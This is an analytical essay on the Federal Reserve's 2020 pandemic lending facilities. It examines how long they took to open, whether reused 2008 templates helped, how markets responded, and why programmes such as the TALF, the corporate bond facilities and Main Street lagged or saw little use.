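Whether these facilities had a predecessor was a poor guide to how long they took to open. The four with a predecessor took about 30 days on average and the four without took about 40, counting the facility for existing bonds as open from its first purchase of exchange-traded funds. Both groups include facilities that opened within a week and facilities that took almost three months or more.

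Whether a facility relied mainly on existing systems predicts the wait much better. The four that did took about five days on average, and none took more than seven. The other four took more than two months on average, and none took less than 28 days.

The template may still have helped a little within each group. Among the facilities that used existing systems, those with a predecessor took four days on average and those without took six and a half. Among the rest, the averages were 57 days with a predecessor and 74 without. Each average covers only two facilities, so these differences are barely evidence.

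The test has two other weaknesses. First, someone who knows that a facility opened quickly can easily decide that it "used existing systems". Second, the quick facilities also had simple designs. Each lent to institutions that the Fed or its clearing bank already dealt with, against assets that were fairly easy to value or that the government guaranteed. The slow ones had to deal with borrowers or securities that the Fed did not normally handle. Existing systems and simple design overlap so closely in this group that we can't tell which mattered more.

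Leaving facilities out could also bias the result. The table omits two new programmes, one for states and cities and one for small and medium-sized businesses. Both took more than a month to open, and neither could run on existing systems, so they fit the pattern. The length of the wait for the business programme, called Main Street, depends on which announcement is counted. The Fed said on 23 March that it expected to announce Main Street soon, and did so on 9 April, 17 days later.

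The 2008 facilities offer a further check because none of them had a template. The dealer and money fund facilities used existing systems and opened one and three days after they were announced, while the commercial paper facility needed new systems and took 20 days. This matches 2020, but the Term Securities Lending Facility fits the pattern less well. It expanded a programme through which the Fed already lent securities to the same dealers, but its first auction took place on 27 March 2008, 16 days after the announcement. The dealer facility had opened ten days before that auction, despite being announced five days after the Term Securities Lending Facility.

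Existing systems therefore seem to allow a lending program to open quickly, but they don't guarantee that it will. The Fed could apparently wait two weeks to hold a securities auction, but it needed to lend to dealers by the Monday after Bear Stearns nearly failed.

### The Bank of England's six days

The Bank of England also had a template for buying commercial paper, having done so in 2009. On 17 March 2020, the same day as the Fed, it and the British Treasury announced the Covid Corporate Financing Facility, which opened on 23 March, six days later. This was much faster than in 2009, when the first purchases came a little under four weeks after the Treasury announced the scheme.

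The British scheme was not obviously easier to set up. The Bank of England created a new company to hold the commercial paper, as the New York Fed did. It also accepted lower-rated issuers than the Fed did, as well as companies that had never sold commercial paper before.

Some differences may have helped the Bank. The British Treasury covered all of the scheme's losses, so the Bank had less to settle about who would bear them. The British commercial paper market is also much smaller than the American one, and the Bank was trying to open fewer other lending programmes than the Fed that month.

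Still, both central banks had bought commercial paper in the earlier crisis, and the Fed took more than four times as long as the other to open its new scheme. This makes it unlikely that the job has to take 28 days when there is a template. It also makes it less likely that a new vehicle must add weeks, although the American registration process or the Fed's choice of outside managers may have done so.

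### How much time did the templates save?

Nobody can observe how long the Fed would have taken in 2020 without its 2008 plans, so any estimate of how much time they saved depends on the comparison used.

In 2020, the Fed announced its revived commercial paper facility 11 days sooner after the start of stress than it had announced the original in 2008, or 18 days sooner if the 2020 count starts on 13 March. This difference overstates the time saved by reusing the 2008 plan, because in 2008 the Fed spent some of the time before its announcement seeing whether its other measures would work.

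Companies with low credit ratings almost entirely stopped issuing bonds on 4 March 2020, two days before the run on money funds began. The Fed had no plan for buying corporate bonds, and it announced its facilities for doing so six days after the commercial paper facility. The gap suggests that having a plan saved about a week, but it may have had more to do with the Fed's priorities, since the Fed had a template for the TALF and still announced it on the same day as the bond facilities.

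The templates seem to have saved about one to two weeks on the commercial paper announcement. They probably could not have saved more than a few days on the other two, because in 2008, without templates, the Fed announced the dealer facility two days after the loan to Bear Stearns and the money fund facility four days after Lehman failed.

It is uncertain whether the 2008 templates made the facilities open sooner or later. The revived commercial paper facility took eight days longer to open than the original, but 22 days less than the corporate bond facilities took to make their first purchases. The bond facilities also needed a new vehicle, but they are probably a bad comparison because bonds vary much more than three-month commercial paper. The original may be a bad comparison too, because in October 2008 the Fed had fewer new programmes to build and companies were more desperate to sell.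 The dealer and money fund facilities took two days longer to open than their originals, with no sign that the templates saved any time.

In the New York Fed's review, Boyarchenko and colleagues write that reviving an old facility was "much easier" than creating a new one, and they list "experience speeds response" among their three main lessons. As evidence, they cite the ability to reuse the 2008 facility's structure and the speed with which the Fed announced its first three facilities. They do not compare how long the old and new versions took to open.

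The statement about ease could well be true even if the one about speed is only partly true. A task can take less work and still finish later if the same people have more tasks to do. Between 17 March and 9 April 2020, the Fed announced all nine of its Section 13(3) facilities, an average of one every two and a half days. If the old plans freed some staff from work on commercial paper, those people could have worked on corporate bonds or loans to cities instead. Part of the time saved would then show up in facilities that had no template, and comparing each revived facility with its original would miss it. Testing this would require records of the staff hours spent on each facility, which the Fed has not published.

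## Did markets calm sooner because they recognised the facilities?

Opening dates matter less if markets recovered when the Fed announced its facilities rather than when it started lending. Some prices improved within days of the announcements, but it is much harder to show that they improved because investors remembered the facilities from 2008. The best evidence comes from the TALF, the programme for securities backed by consumer and business loans. Its announcement moved prices immediately in 2020 but not in 2008, though investors had other reasons for relief in 2020 that may explain the difference.

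### How a promise to lend can stop a run

Suppose a profitable company has $100 million of commercial paper outstanding, with $20 million falling due each week, and $30 million in cash. If nobody renews, it can repay everyone due in the first week and half of those due in the second. An investor whose paper matures in week four would not get paid on time. Investors therefore insist on paper that matures within days, so more of the debt falls due sooner and the company would run out of cash faster.

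Suppose the Fed announces that it will buy the company's new paper from week two. The investor in week four can expect to be repaid with the Fed's money, so has less reason to pull out. If all the investors reason this way, they keep renewing, and the company may never sell the Fed anything. Liberty Street Economics' *The Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2020) likewise describes the 2020 facility as a source of confidence that issuers could replace their maturing paper.

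The promise works only if investors believe that the facility will open before the company's cash runs out, that the company will qualify, and that it can afford the price. A known design could make all three easier to believe. In March 2020 anyone could look up who had qualified in 2008 and what they had paid, and could see that the Fed had kept its promise to buy.

Investors in money market funds also watch each other. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that withdrawals in March 2020 sped up as a fund's weekly liquid assets approached 30 percent, the level below which it could charge fees or suspend withdrawals. The share of assets a fund could turn into cash within a day made no difference, although that might matter more to a worried investor. Nor did withdrawals speed up near 30 percent in 2008, before the rule existed.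 This suggests that many investors withdrew because they feared what other investors' withdrawals might do to the fund, a fear that a backstop should relieve.

Held told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that the 2008 facilities gave the Fed programs it could announce at once, even if they were not ready to open. Staff were "hopeful that there would be an announcement effect". This was one reason, he said, to keep old features, since changing them might confuse people and weaken the effect. His account is good evidence of what the Fed was trying to do, but he does not measure whether it worked.

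### Commercial paper after 17 March

Boyarchenko and colleagues report that the spread on one-week commercial paper from top-rated non-financial companies fell from 117 basis points to 11 between the announcement on 17 March and the first purchase on 14 April. The spread on three-month paper from these companies kept rising for two weeks after the announcement, peaked at 322 basis points on 1 April, and was still 125 when the facility opened.

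| Non-financial commercial paper, spread in basis points | 17 March | 14 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week, top-rated | 117 | 11 | -106 |
| Three-month, top-rated | About 180 | 125 | About -55 |
| One-week, second-tier | 322 | 93 | -229 |
| Three-month, second-tier | | | About -50 |

This is the opposite of what we would expect if the facility had worked simply as a backstop. One-week paper sold on 17 March fell due on 24 March, three weeks before the facility could buy anything. Three-month paper sold that day fell due in June, when the facility was open, so the promise of a backstop should have helped three-month paper more.

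One possible reason is that prime funds wanted to rebuild their weekly liquid assets. Paper maturing within a week counts towards these, so funds could start buying it again while still avoiding anything longer. Investors may also have worried that a company would be downgraded or fail before June, and the facility gave only limited help with a downgrade and none with a failure.

The second-tier figures are also hard to interpret. The facility did not accept second-tier paper, except from companies downgraded after 17 March, yet the one-week second-tier spread fell by more than twice as many basis points as the top-rated spread. The two three-month spreads fell by about the same amount over these four weeks. Boyarchenko and colleagues think that stabilising the top-rated market also helped lower-rated issuers, and they say ineligible paper responded less strongly. That fits the following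 months, since three-month second-tier spreads did not return to normal until late summer. It is less clear from the first four weeks, when second-tier spreads had further to fall and the dealer facility was accepting some second-tier paper as collateral.

It is uncertain when three-month spreads began to fall. A May 2020 Liberty Street Economics post by three economists reported that top-rated non-financial spreads started falling on 25 March, from 220 basis points. The 2022 review, by the same three economists and a fourth, puts the peak a week later, at 322 basis points. The Fed announced a large package of measures and opened the money fund facility on 23 March, so spreads began to fall two days afterwards according to the post, but more than a week afterwards according to the review.

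Investors also kept distinguishing between companies. Boyarchenko and colleagues looked separately at top-rated issuers in industries that lost at least 15 percent of their jobs between January and April, such as airlines and hotels. These issuers' one-week spreads fell more slowly at first than those of other top-rated companies, and caught up only in the summer. The Fed had made both groups the same promise, so the gap presumably reflects doubts about the companies that no lending facility could remove.

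### Is low use a sign of success?

The vehicle for buying commercial paper never held more than $4.3 billion in 2020, compared with nearly $350 billion in the 2008 crisis. Boyarchenko and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against it, because a backstop can prevent a run just by existing. The logic is sound, but use would also have been low if the facility had been too expensive, too late or unnecessary. They also mention other reasons for the difference, including a quicker market recovery and banks with enough capital to lend to companies themselves.

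Prices help to separate these possibilities. An issuer that sold its full limit to the vehicle once would have paid a spread of 110 basis points plus the registration fee, which comes to another 40 basis points a year over three months. By 14 April the market spread was 125, so many top-rated companies could already borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Two weeks earlier, when the market spread was 322, the vehicle would have saved such a company about

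$100 million × 1.72% × 90/360 = $430,000

on every $100 million of paper. Part of the reason for low use is therefore that the facility opened after the worst had passed. Companies that needed three-month money in late March had to pay the market price, borrow for a few days at a time or draw on their banks.

The vehicle's $49.1 million profit gives a rough idea of how many companies wanted insurance. Three months' interest on $4.3 billion of paper, at about 1.2 percent a year, is only $13 million, so most of the remaining $36 million was probably registration fees. At 0.1 percent, $36 million in fees would give issuers the right to sell about $36 billion of paper, around eight times what they sold. This fits the idea that companies valued the backstop without needing it. But in October 2008, issuers had registered within a week to sell up to $580 billion. Most companies in 2020 evidently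 did not feel they had to pay to register in advance, perhaps because they could register as late as two business days before a sale.

The other two revived facilities did a lot of lending.

| Facility | First crisis | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper, peak holdings | Nearly $350 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Dealers, peak loans | $155.8 billion | Just over $35 billion |
| Money funds, total assets pledged | About $200 billion | $58 billion |
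| Money funds, as a share of industry assets | About 10% | Just under 8% |

The 2008 dealer figure is from Adrian and Schaumburg (2012) and refers to a single day, 29 September, while the 2020 figure is a weekly average. In 2020 dealers used the facility much less than they had after Lehman failed, but about as much as in the spring of 2008, when borrowing peaked at around $40 billion. Martin and McLaughlin find the similarity to spring 2008 striking because dealers were financing far fewer private securities through tri-party repo by 2020. Money funds used their facility almost as heavily as in 2008, relative to the size of their industry. So the argument that the Fed calmed markets without lending applies mainly to commercial paper.

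### The TALF in 2009 and 2020

The TALF is the closest thing to a test of whether recognition calmed markets sooner, because in both crises the Fed announced it months before lending to any investors through it.

*The Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility* (Caviness, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compares the programme's launches in the two crises. In the first crisis, spreads fell significantly after 3 March 2009, when the Fed set the date for the first loan applications and clarified the details. That was more than three months after the Fed announced the programme. In 2020 they fell straight after the announcement on 23 March. By 9 April the spread on top-rated three-year bonds backed by ordinary car loans had dropped from 200 basis points to 95. When the Fed published detailed answers to investors' questions on 12 May, most of these spreads hardly moved, which suggests that investors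 already thought they knew how the programme would work.

There is more direct evidence that investors remembered the first TALF. Right after the 2020 version was announced, they expected similar returns, from high single digits to the mid-teens, and asset managers began marketing funds set up only to borrow from it. They expected to borrow $30 billion to $50 billion. But spreads narrowed, and by the first application date, 17 June, expected returns had fallen to low single digits. Investors requested just under $5 billion over the life of the programme, and nothing against bonds backed by car loans or credit cards. It seems plausible that some investors bought early because they remembered how profitable the first TALF had been, and that their buying removed most of the profit from using the new one.

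Caviness and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of the fall in spreads was due to the TALF. They compared weekly changes in spreads on securities the TALF accepted with those on securities it did not, using 1,224 observations from January 2020 to May 2021. They controlled for each security's average change and for movements common to all securities in a given week, to remove the effect of general economic news. The estimated effect is how much more spreads on eligible securities fell in the week of the announcement than spreads on ineligible ones.

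| Announcement | Securities | Extra change in spread, basis points | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Eligible from the start | -44.6 | -1.83 |
| 23 March | Became eligible on 9 April | -90.7 | -1.81 |
| 9 April | Eligible from the start | -3.2 | -1.23 |
| 9 April | Became eligible that day | -21.7 | -6.79 |

The March estimates are large but imprecise, and both are significant only at the 10 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 44.6 basis point fall runs from a fall of about 92 basis points to a rise of 3. The sample is also small, since 1,224 observations over 17 months is only about 17 securities in any one week. The larger estimate rests on two series, for bonds backed by commercial mortgages and bonds backed by loans to heavily indebted companies.

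Spreads fell most on securities that the TALF did not yet accept. Caviness and colleagues suggest that investors expected the Fed to add them. This fits recognition well for commercial mortgage bonds, because the first TALF had eventually lent against them. But the first TALF never accepted company loan bonds, and their spreads had not responded to its announcements. Investors in those bonds in 2020 must have been guessing that the Fed would go further than it had in the first TALF, or reacting to something else.

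Ratings could also explain the difference, because all the eligible securities were top-rated, while several in the comparison group were rated near the bottom of investment grade. Good news of any kind might have brought buyers back to the safest bonds first. Allowing each security its own average change does not remove this problem, because the effect would appear in the same week the regression is meant to explain. The April result for newly eligible securities is more convincing, since securities already in the programme barely moved, but it measures the value of becoming eligible, which has little to do with memory of 2009.

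The contrast with the first crisis also has weaknesses. Spreads widened further and for longer in 2008 than in 2020, which Caviness and colleagues point out left room for a bigger reversal once the first TALF was running. The first TALF was announced while banks were still in serious trouble, and the second on the same day as several other large Fed measures.

The lending itself may still have mattered. *Crisis Liquidity Facilities When Arbitrageurs Are Constrained*, a Chicago Fed working paper first issued in 2022, uses TALF data to show that supplying liquidity lowers spreads, especially on riskier securities. Its results also suggest a drawback to caution, since rejecting some collateral reduces participation by investors who are short of capital. In 2020, Caviness and colleagues found that spreads on the securities investors were borrowing against fell by an extra 13 and 17 basis points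 on two application dates, but rose by 6 on another. They found no significant effect on the amount of new securities issued.

### Money funds that could and could not use the facility

The money fund facility is easier to study because it did not cover some similar funds and assets. Li and colleagues compared US institutional prime funds with offshore ones, which invested in the same kinds of dollar assets but could not sell them through the facility. In the two weeks after it opened, daily flows at the US institutional funds improved on average by about 1.5 percentage points of their assets. This recovery was larger and much faster than at the offshore funds, and it was strongest at US institutional funds with few liquid assets.

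Anadu and colleagues tested whether the facility helped funds more when a larger share of their portfolio was hard to sell. They measured that share in December 2019, before the trouble began. Among US institutional funds, a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a 0.4 percentage point improvement in daily flows after the facility opened, or about 8 percentage points over 20 business days. They found no such pattern among offshore funds, which could not use the facility, or among retail funds, whose investors had not been reacting to liquidity.

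They also compared interest rates on assets that were eligible for the facility with rates on those that were not. Over the following month, rates on top-rated commercial paper fell by about 0.9 percentage points more than rates on second-tier paper. Much of this gap may reflect risk. When they allowed second-tier rates to respond differently to the VIX, a measure of expected share price volatility, the estimate shrank to between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, and the estimate for overnight rates was no longer statistically significant.

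Anadu and colleagues' comparison of bank deposits was more robust. They chose deposits partly because the commercial paper facility did not buy them. The facility they were studying accepted tradable certificates of deposit but not non-tradable deposits. For maturities of up to a week, rates on tradable certificates fell by about 0.2 percentage points more than rates on non-tradable deposits, and controlling for the VIX made almost no difference. However, dealers could also pledge tradable certificates at the dealer facility, which may explain some of the larger fall.

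These studies are good evidence that the facility slowed the run, but they don't show whether the announcement or the lending did it. Anadu and colleagues got similar results when they dated the effect from the announcement, the opening or the day banks could first pledge certificates of deposit. Those dates fall within a week of each other and flows are noisy, so the effects are hard to separate.

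The timing of withdrawals is some evidence that the lending itself helped calm investors. Prime funds lost another $28 billion between 23 March and the end of the month, and more than half of that left in the first two days, before banks could pledge certificates of deposit. These investors knew that the Fed had rescued money funds before, but many kept withdrawing until the facility was supplying cash. Institutional funds with larger withdrawals also used the facility more, selling about $337 million more through it for each extra $1 billion that investors had withdrawn by 20 March.

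A crude comparison with 2008 also suggests that recognition did not make a big difference. If it had, the second run should have been smaller, but prime funds lost almost the same share of their assets in both. The comparison is somewhat biased against the 2020 facility, because in 2008 the Treasury also guaranteed fund investors against losses and the Fed announced its help much earlier in the run.

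### What dealers did with the Fed's loans

Dealers need funding to hold newly issued commercial paper and certificates of deposit until they resell them to investors. Carlson and Macchiavelli (2021), in *Primary markets for short-term debt and the stabilizing effects of the PDCF*, matched confidential records of each security sold in March and April 2020 with records of what dealers pledged to the Fed. They compared securities that backed a new Fed loan on a given day with others on the same day, and with other securities from the same issuer.

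Dealers' use of the facility was associated with larger sales of commercial paper. For top-rated paper, the difference was about 10 percent of the average on a logarithmic measure of issuance, and it was larger for second-tier paper. Pledged certificates of deposit did not sell in larger amounts, but they cost the issuing bank about 30 basis points less, compared with an average spread of 130 basis points. The price of commercial paper did not differ significantly.

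Carlson and Macchiavelli present these findings only as associations. A dealer stuck with an unusually large issue has more reason to borrow from the Fed, which would produce the same pattern for commercial paper even if the loans changed nothing. They do have evidence against another explanation, that dealers picked the highest-yielding securities to profit from cheap Fed loans. Pledged securities should then have had higher spreads, but the certificates had lower ones. The pattern also appeared only in securities sold through dealers, not in those issuers sold directly to investors, as one would expect if the loans were helping dealers do their job.

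Martin and McLaughlin cite a study by O'Hara and Zhou which found that dealers began rebuilding their inventories of corporate bonds almost immediately after the facility was introduced. This is evidence that the loans themselves helped, beyond the comfort of knowing they were available. However, the rebuilding could also reflect greater confidence, and the study also covers the Fed's later purchases of corporate bonds.

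### The other rescue measures

The Fed cut its policy rate close to zero and started buying bonds before it announced any of these facilities. Its purchases of Treasuries and mortgage-backed securities soon exceeded $100 billion a day, according to the New York Fed. They reduced dealers' bond holdings and gave investors the cash they were trying to raise, which probably eased the pressure to withdraw from money funds. On 23 March the Fed promised to buy as much of these securities as needed, and announced the TALF and two facilities for corporate bonds. Four days later Congress passed the CARES Act, which made companies less likely to default.

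The rate cuts are the easiest of these explanations to set aside. Spreads are measured against a near-riskless rate, which also falls when the Fed cuts, so a lower policy rate does not automatically narrow them. The cuts may still have helped companies survive, but they can't easily explain differences between assets that were eligible for a facility and similar ones that weren't.

Bond purchases and the CARES Act are more serious rival explanations, because they plausibly helped the safest private assets first, and those were mostly the ones the facilities accepted. Their effects could also be much larger than the estimated effects of the facilities. On 9 April the Fed announced another round of programmes, and over the next week the spread on top-rated bonds backed by subprime car loans fell from 300 basis points to 165, even though Caviness and colleagues class these bonds as ineligible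 for the TALF. That fall of 135 basis points is three times their estimate of the TALF's effect on eligible securities in March.

The rival explanations also fit some of the dates poorly. In the later set of figures, three-month commercial paper spreads kept rising through the 23 March package and the CARES Act, as they had after the facility's own announcement.

### Announcements with nothing to recognise

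The corporate bond facilities are the best reason to doubt that markets had to recognise a facility to be calmed by it. The Fed had never intervened in the corporate bond market before. Yet the New York Fed's review describes a "dramatic effect" on prices and trading conditions when the Fed announced the facilities, and companies started issuing new bonds again. One facility eventually bought $14 billion of bonds and funds, in a market of more than $9.6 trillion, and the other bought nothing.

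Held's explanation is that the announcement was concrete enough to show the Fed was serious. The Fed published term sheets at the start and, within the week, named the investment firm BlackRock as manager and explained how it would handle conflicts of interest. Such details may partly substitute for the familiarity of a revived facility. Investors could also have been relying on a more general memory of 2008, when the Fed announced several unfamiliar programmes and followed through. That would be a kind of recognition, but it would not depend on reusing any particular design.

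A better test could compare money funds whose managers had sold assets through the 2008 facility with funds whose managers had not, to see whether investors in the first group stopped withdrawing sooner. None of the studies here does this, so the case that familiarity calmed markets sooner rests mostly on the TALF, where it probably helped investors act before they had the details.

The old plans may have calmed markets sooner simply by letting the Fed act faster. If they allowed the Fed to announce its commercial paper facility one or two weeks earlier, any relief from that announcement also came earlier, even for investors who had never heard of the 2008 version.

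## What happened where no template existed, or the template fitted badly?

Singh raised the TALF with the Treasury in late February 2020, before any of the other old facilities, but it was the last of the four revived ones to open. The Fed had a complete template for it but chose to build something larger. The Fed had no recent template for corporate bonds, cities or mid-sized companies. It had the right tool for the Treasury market, but had last used it on this scale for a different purpose.

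### Why the TALF took three months

Lenders pool car loans, credit card balances or small business loans and sell bonds that pay out as the borrowers repay. If investors stop buying these bonds, lenders have less money for new loans. Sales of new bonds fell by more than 70 percent between February and April 2020. The 2020 TALF, like the original, lent investors most of the money to buy the bonds.

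Suppose an investor buys $100 million of top-rated bonds that yield 3 percent a year. The TALF lends $90 million for three years at 1.5 percent, and the investor puts in the other $10 million. The investor earns $3 million a year and pays $1.35 million in interest, a return of 16.5 percent on its own money. If the bonds yield only 1.7 percent, the return drops to 3.5 percent, so demand for the loans fades as markets recover and yields fall. The loan is non-recourse, so if the bonds fall to $80 million, the investor can hand them over and lose its $10 million, and the TALF's special purpose vehicle bears the other $10 million. The share investors actually had to put in ranged from 5 to 25 percent, depending on the type of bond and its remaining term.

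Caviness and colleagues, in the New York Fed's review, blame the delay on the new TALF's greater complexity. It accepted more types of bond, each with its own market conventions, and took applications for every type twice a month. The 2009 TALF held one round a month for bonds backed by commercial mortgages and another for everything else.

The second TALF took 86 days to open, which was faster than the first, but the claim that the first took five months seems to be a mistake. The Fed announced the first TALF on 25 November 2008 and took applications from 17 March 2009, 112 days later, or less than four months. The second was therefore 26 days faster, rather than about two months.

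The explanation is only partly convincing. Accepting more types of bond meant writing more rules before opening, but a second monthly round mostly added work afterwards. The main new type, bonds backed by loans to heavily indebted companies, attracted no applications until 21 October and accounted for $480 million of the roughly $5 billion that investors requested. Bonds backed by small business loans accounted for $2.9 billion. If the Fed had opened with the 2009 list and added to it later, it might have started sooner and lent nearly as much. It may still have been worth promising in March to accept more types, but the Fed could have done that and opened in stages.

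Singh told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that the new TALF also had no asset manager. It might have needed one to deal with bonds handed over by investors who defaulted. Nobody had defaulted in the first TALF, so the old plan had never been tested in this way.

### Money and conditions from the CARES Act

The CARES Act of 27 March 2020 provided about $450 billion to absorb losses in the Fed's lending facilities. As in the revived commercial paper facility, the Treasury put money into the special purpose vehicles and took the first losses. For most corporate bonds, each $1 from the Treasury could support $10 of purchases. If a vehicle with $10 billion of Treasury money bought $100 billion of bonds and lost 6 percent, the Treasury would lose $6 billion and the Fed nothing. Riskier bonds needed more Treasury money, with each $1 supporting between $3 and $7 of purchases.

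| Facility | Treasury commitment | Largest possible size | Lent or bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds (two facilities) | $75 billion | $750 billion | $14 billion |
| States and cities | $35 billion | $500 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Main Street | $75 billion | $600 billion | $17.5 billion |
| TALF | $10 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion |

Together these facilities used about 2 percent of their capacity. Officials had wanted the capacity to look excessive because, as Singh said, "the bigger the bazooka, the less likely it is we'll get any usage." But the terms also kept borrowers away, especially in the Main Street programme.

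The money came with conditions that had no counterpart in 2008. Companies selling new bonds to the Fed had to be American, have most of their employees in the United States, and meet conflict-of-interest rules. Main Street borrowers had to accept limits on pay, dividends and share buybacks until a year after they repaid the loan. The revived commercial paper and money fund facilities kept their older Treasury money, so the Act's conditions did not apply to them.

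Singh said the Fed would have preferred a single vehicle, so that it could move the Treasury's money to wherever losses appeared. The Treasury insisted on separate ones so that Congress could see which market each dollar supported. Held told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that separate vehicles also made the accounts clearer.

In November 2020 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, asked for the unused money back, and the facilities in the table stopped lending around the end of the year. Singh thought this was premature, with a pandemic winter ahead. According to Steven Kelly, who interviewed both men for the Yale programme, Congress also barred the Treasury from using its Exchange Stabilization Fund for future facilities that were the same as these, apart from the TALF. The Fed now had templates for corporate bonds, cities and mid-sized companies, but no longer had the easiest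 way to fund those facilities.

### Corporate bonds

Held described the corporate bond facilities as "a little bit more adjacent" to what the Fed had done before. Several parts closely resembled the commercial paper facility, including the vehicle, the outside manager, a limit based on each company's past peak debt, and an exception for companies downgraded after the announcement. But the Fed had never bought corporate bonds, and Held said officials worried about a slippery slope towards doing the job of private lenders or other parts of government.

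The Fed had to decide which existing bonds to buy without favouring particular industries. Staff built an index of all the eligible bonds, which the Fed published and bought roughly in proportion to. As a result, the industries the pandemic had hit hardest got no extra help. The index took time to build, so the Fed began with exchange-traded funds. No such fund excluded banks and foreign companies, so the Fed indirectly bought some debt that its own rules barred it from buying directly.

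The Fed also had to decide how fast to buy. Staff combined measures of spreads and trading costs into a daily score, and the Fed bought more when the score showed worse market conditions. Purchases of individual bonds averaged about $125 million a day for the first six weeks and later settled at $20 million. According to the New York Fed's review, staff had initially chosen measures to capture how the market broke down in March 2020. For example, spreads on three-year bonds had risen above those on five-year bonds, and it is hard to say whether this happened in earlier crises. Anyone who reuses the score could therefore repeat the problem with the 2008 templates by looking for the symptoms of the last crisis.

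Pricing new bonds was harder, because a troubled company's bonds may have no reliable market price. The Fed planned to start from the price of the company's existing bonds, or of similar companies' bonds if it had none. It would keep the spread between roughly the historical median for the company's rating and a level that markets had exceeded only 3 to 5 percent of the time, and charge a 1 percent fee. These terms would have made borrowing from the Fed expensive in normal markets and relatively cheap in a panic. By the time the facility opened, companies could sell bonds to private investors again, and no company applied.

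The Fed had some experience of dealing with company defaults, from managing the assets it took on in the Bear Stearns and AIG rescues. Singh thought the old approach fitted badly. In his account, the Fed had aimed after 2008 to recover as much money as possible for taxpayers, however much the sales disrupted the market. In 2020 it worried that selling distressed debt would hurt the companies and markets it was trying to support. It had not settled on a new policy when Singh left in February 2021.

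### States and cities

More than 50,000 issuers borrow in the municipal bond market, and the Fed could not deal with all of them. Most are legally required to balance their operating budgets, so they borrow long-term for projects such as bridges and schools and use short-term notes only to cover cash shortfalls within the year. Many states faced such a shortfall in 2020 because the federal government moved the tax deadline from April to July, and state income tax payments moved with it.

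The Fed first offered, on 9 April, to lend to states, cities of more than a million people and counties of more than two million. It hoped that states would pass money on to smaller places. After criticism, it lowered the minimum populations to 250,000 for cities and 500,000 for counties on 27 April. In June it made sure every state had at least two eligible cities or counties, and added some bodies that rely on fees, such as transit systems and airports. It also lengthened the maximum loan from two years to three.

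Each borrower's limit was 20 percent of the revenue it had raised itself in 2017. Across the sector, these limits added up to about $500 billion, though governments had issued less than $100 billion of short-term notes in 2019. Kent Hiteshew, the specialist the Board had brought in, later said the size was meant to show commitment rather than to estimate demand.

Some of the municipal facility's pricing looks similar to the commercial paper facility's, including a spread over the overnight index swap rate and a fee of 0.1 percent. The spread initially ranged from 150 basis points for the highest-rated borrowers to 590 for those below investment grade. In August the Fed cut every spread by 50 basis points, but most governments could still borrow more cheaply from investors. New Jersey considered selling $4 billion of debt to the municipal facility but borrowed from investors instead.

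Only two borrowers used the Municipal Liquidity Facility. Illinois borrowed $3.2 billion, and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority borrowed its full limit of almost $3.4 billion. The authority paid 1.93 percent on its first loan, which was for $451 million. The best private offers were 2.79 percent, so it saved about $3.9 million a year.

Held said the Fed "went down a number of different paths" before it found a workable structure. The Fed bought existing corporate bonds but decided not to buy existing municipal ones, because it did not want to do more than the market needed. Municipal borrowing recovered and reached a record $484 billion in 2020. The New York Fed's review attributes part of the recovery to the facility, but it is hard to separate the facility's effect from those of federal aid, the money fund facility and tax revenue that held up better than forecasters had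 feared.

### Main Street

The Main Street Lending Program was for companies too small to sell bonds but too large for the Paycheck Protection Program, which was generally limited to businesses with up to 500 employees. The Fed announced it before there was a term sheet. Held, whose bank did not run the programme, thought the early announcement was meant to let people know the Fed was working on the problem. He also recalled criticism that the government had not done enough for ordinary businesses in the 2008 crisis.

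An early announcement probably helped less with bank loans to mid-sized companies than with bonds. Bond investors can react to a promise within minutes by paying more. These loans rarely trade, so there is no market price for a promise to raise, and the bank still has to decide whether to lend. Banks tightened their lending standards in the first half of 2020, according to Fed surveys.

For these loans, the Fed also had no credit ratings or standard terms to build on, and it had too few loan officers to make thousands of loans itself. So it asked banks to make the loans and offered to buy 95 percent of each one. Suppose a company earned $5 million in 2019, before interest, tax and depreciation, and already owes $10 million. The basic version of the programme capped total debt at four times earnings, so the company can borrow another $10 million. The bank makes the loan, sells $9.5 million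 of it to the Boston Fed's vehicle and keeps $500,000. If the company defaults and lenders recover half the money, the vehicle loses $4.75 million and the bank loses $250,000. Making banks keep 5 percent of each loan was supposed to stop them from passing only their worst loans to the Fed.

Every borrower paid 3 percentage points over a benchmark rate, made no interest payments for a year and repaid most of the loan in the fifth year. With a single price, the Fed did not need a model to value each loan. But most companies that borrowed from large banks were already paying a lower rate, and banks had little reason to lend to riskier companies at the same price.

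Main Street had a distant precedent. From 1934 to 1958 the Federal Reserve could lend directly to businesses, or share loans with banks that kept at least 20 percent of the risk. By May 1935 it had approved 961 direct loans worth $44 million. These loans showed that the idea could work, but staff in 2020 could not reuse the paperwork. They needed a website through which banks could submit loans, checks against fraud, new contracts and about 100 pages of answers to questions. They could, however, estimate losses using figures from the stress tests the Fed had run on large banks in 2018 and 2019.

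The Main Street Lending Program bought its first loans in July. By the end of June, borrowers in the Paycheck Protection Program and similar schemes abroad had already done between half and three-quarters of their borrowing. About half of Main Street's lending came in its last month. It ended with 1,830 loans worth $17.5 billion. That was 3 percent of its capacity, though it was a larger sum than in any of the Fed's other pandemic programmes for buying debt. About half of the 643 lenders that registered never sold it a loan.

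The New York Fed's review attributes the long wait to the lack of a blueprint and the complexity of the loans. British and French schemes started faster because they used existing infrastructure, and those governments guaranteed loans rather than buying shares in them. A guarantee would have been simpler for banks but would have left taxpayers with more of the risk. A template would have shortened the wait, but the government would still have had to decide how much risk to take, and that decision also limited how much Main Street lent.

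### Preparing for the previous crisis

The commercial paper facility, which was limited to top-rated issuers, is the clearest case of a template that suited 2008 better than 2020. Held said that officials did not want to be "fighting the last war" and tried to direct help to where this crisis was doing damage. They mostly added new facilities rather than redesigning old ones. This let them announce the old ones quickly, but it left a gap for companies with second-tier commercial paper. These companies usually have investment-grade bond ratings, so many could in principle have sold bonds to the Fed instead. But that option did not open until 29 June, and it did not suit companies that needed money for three months well.

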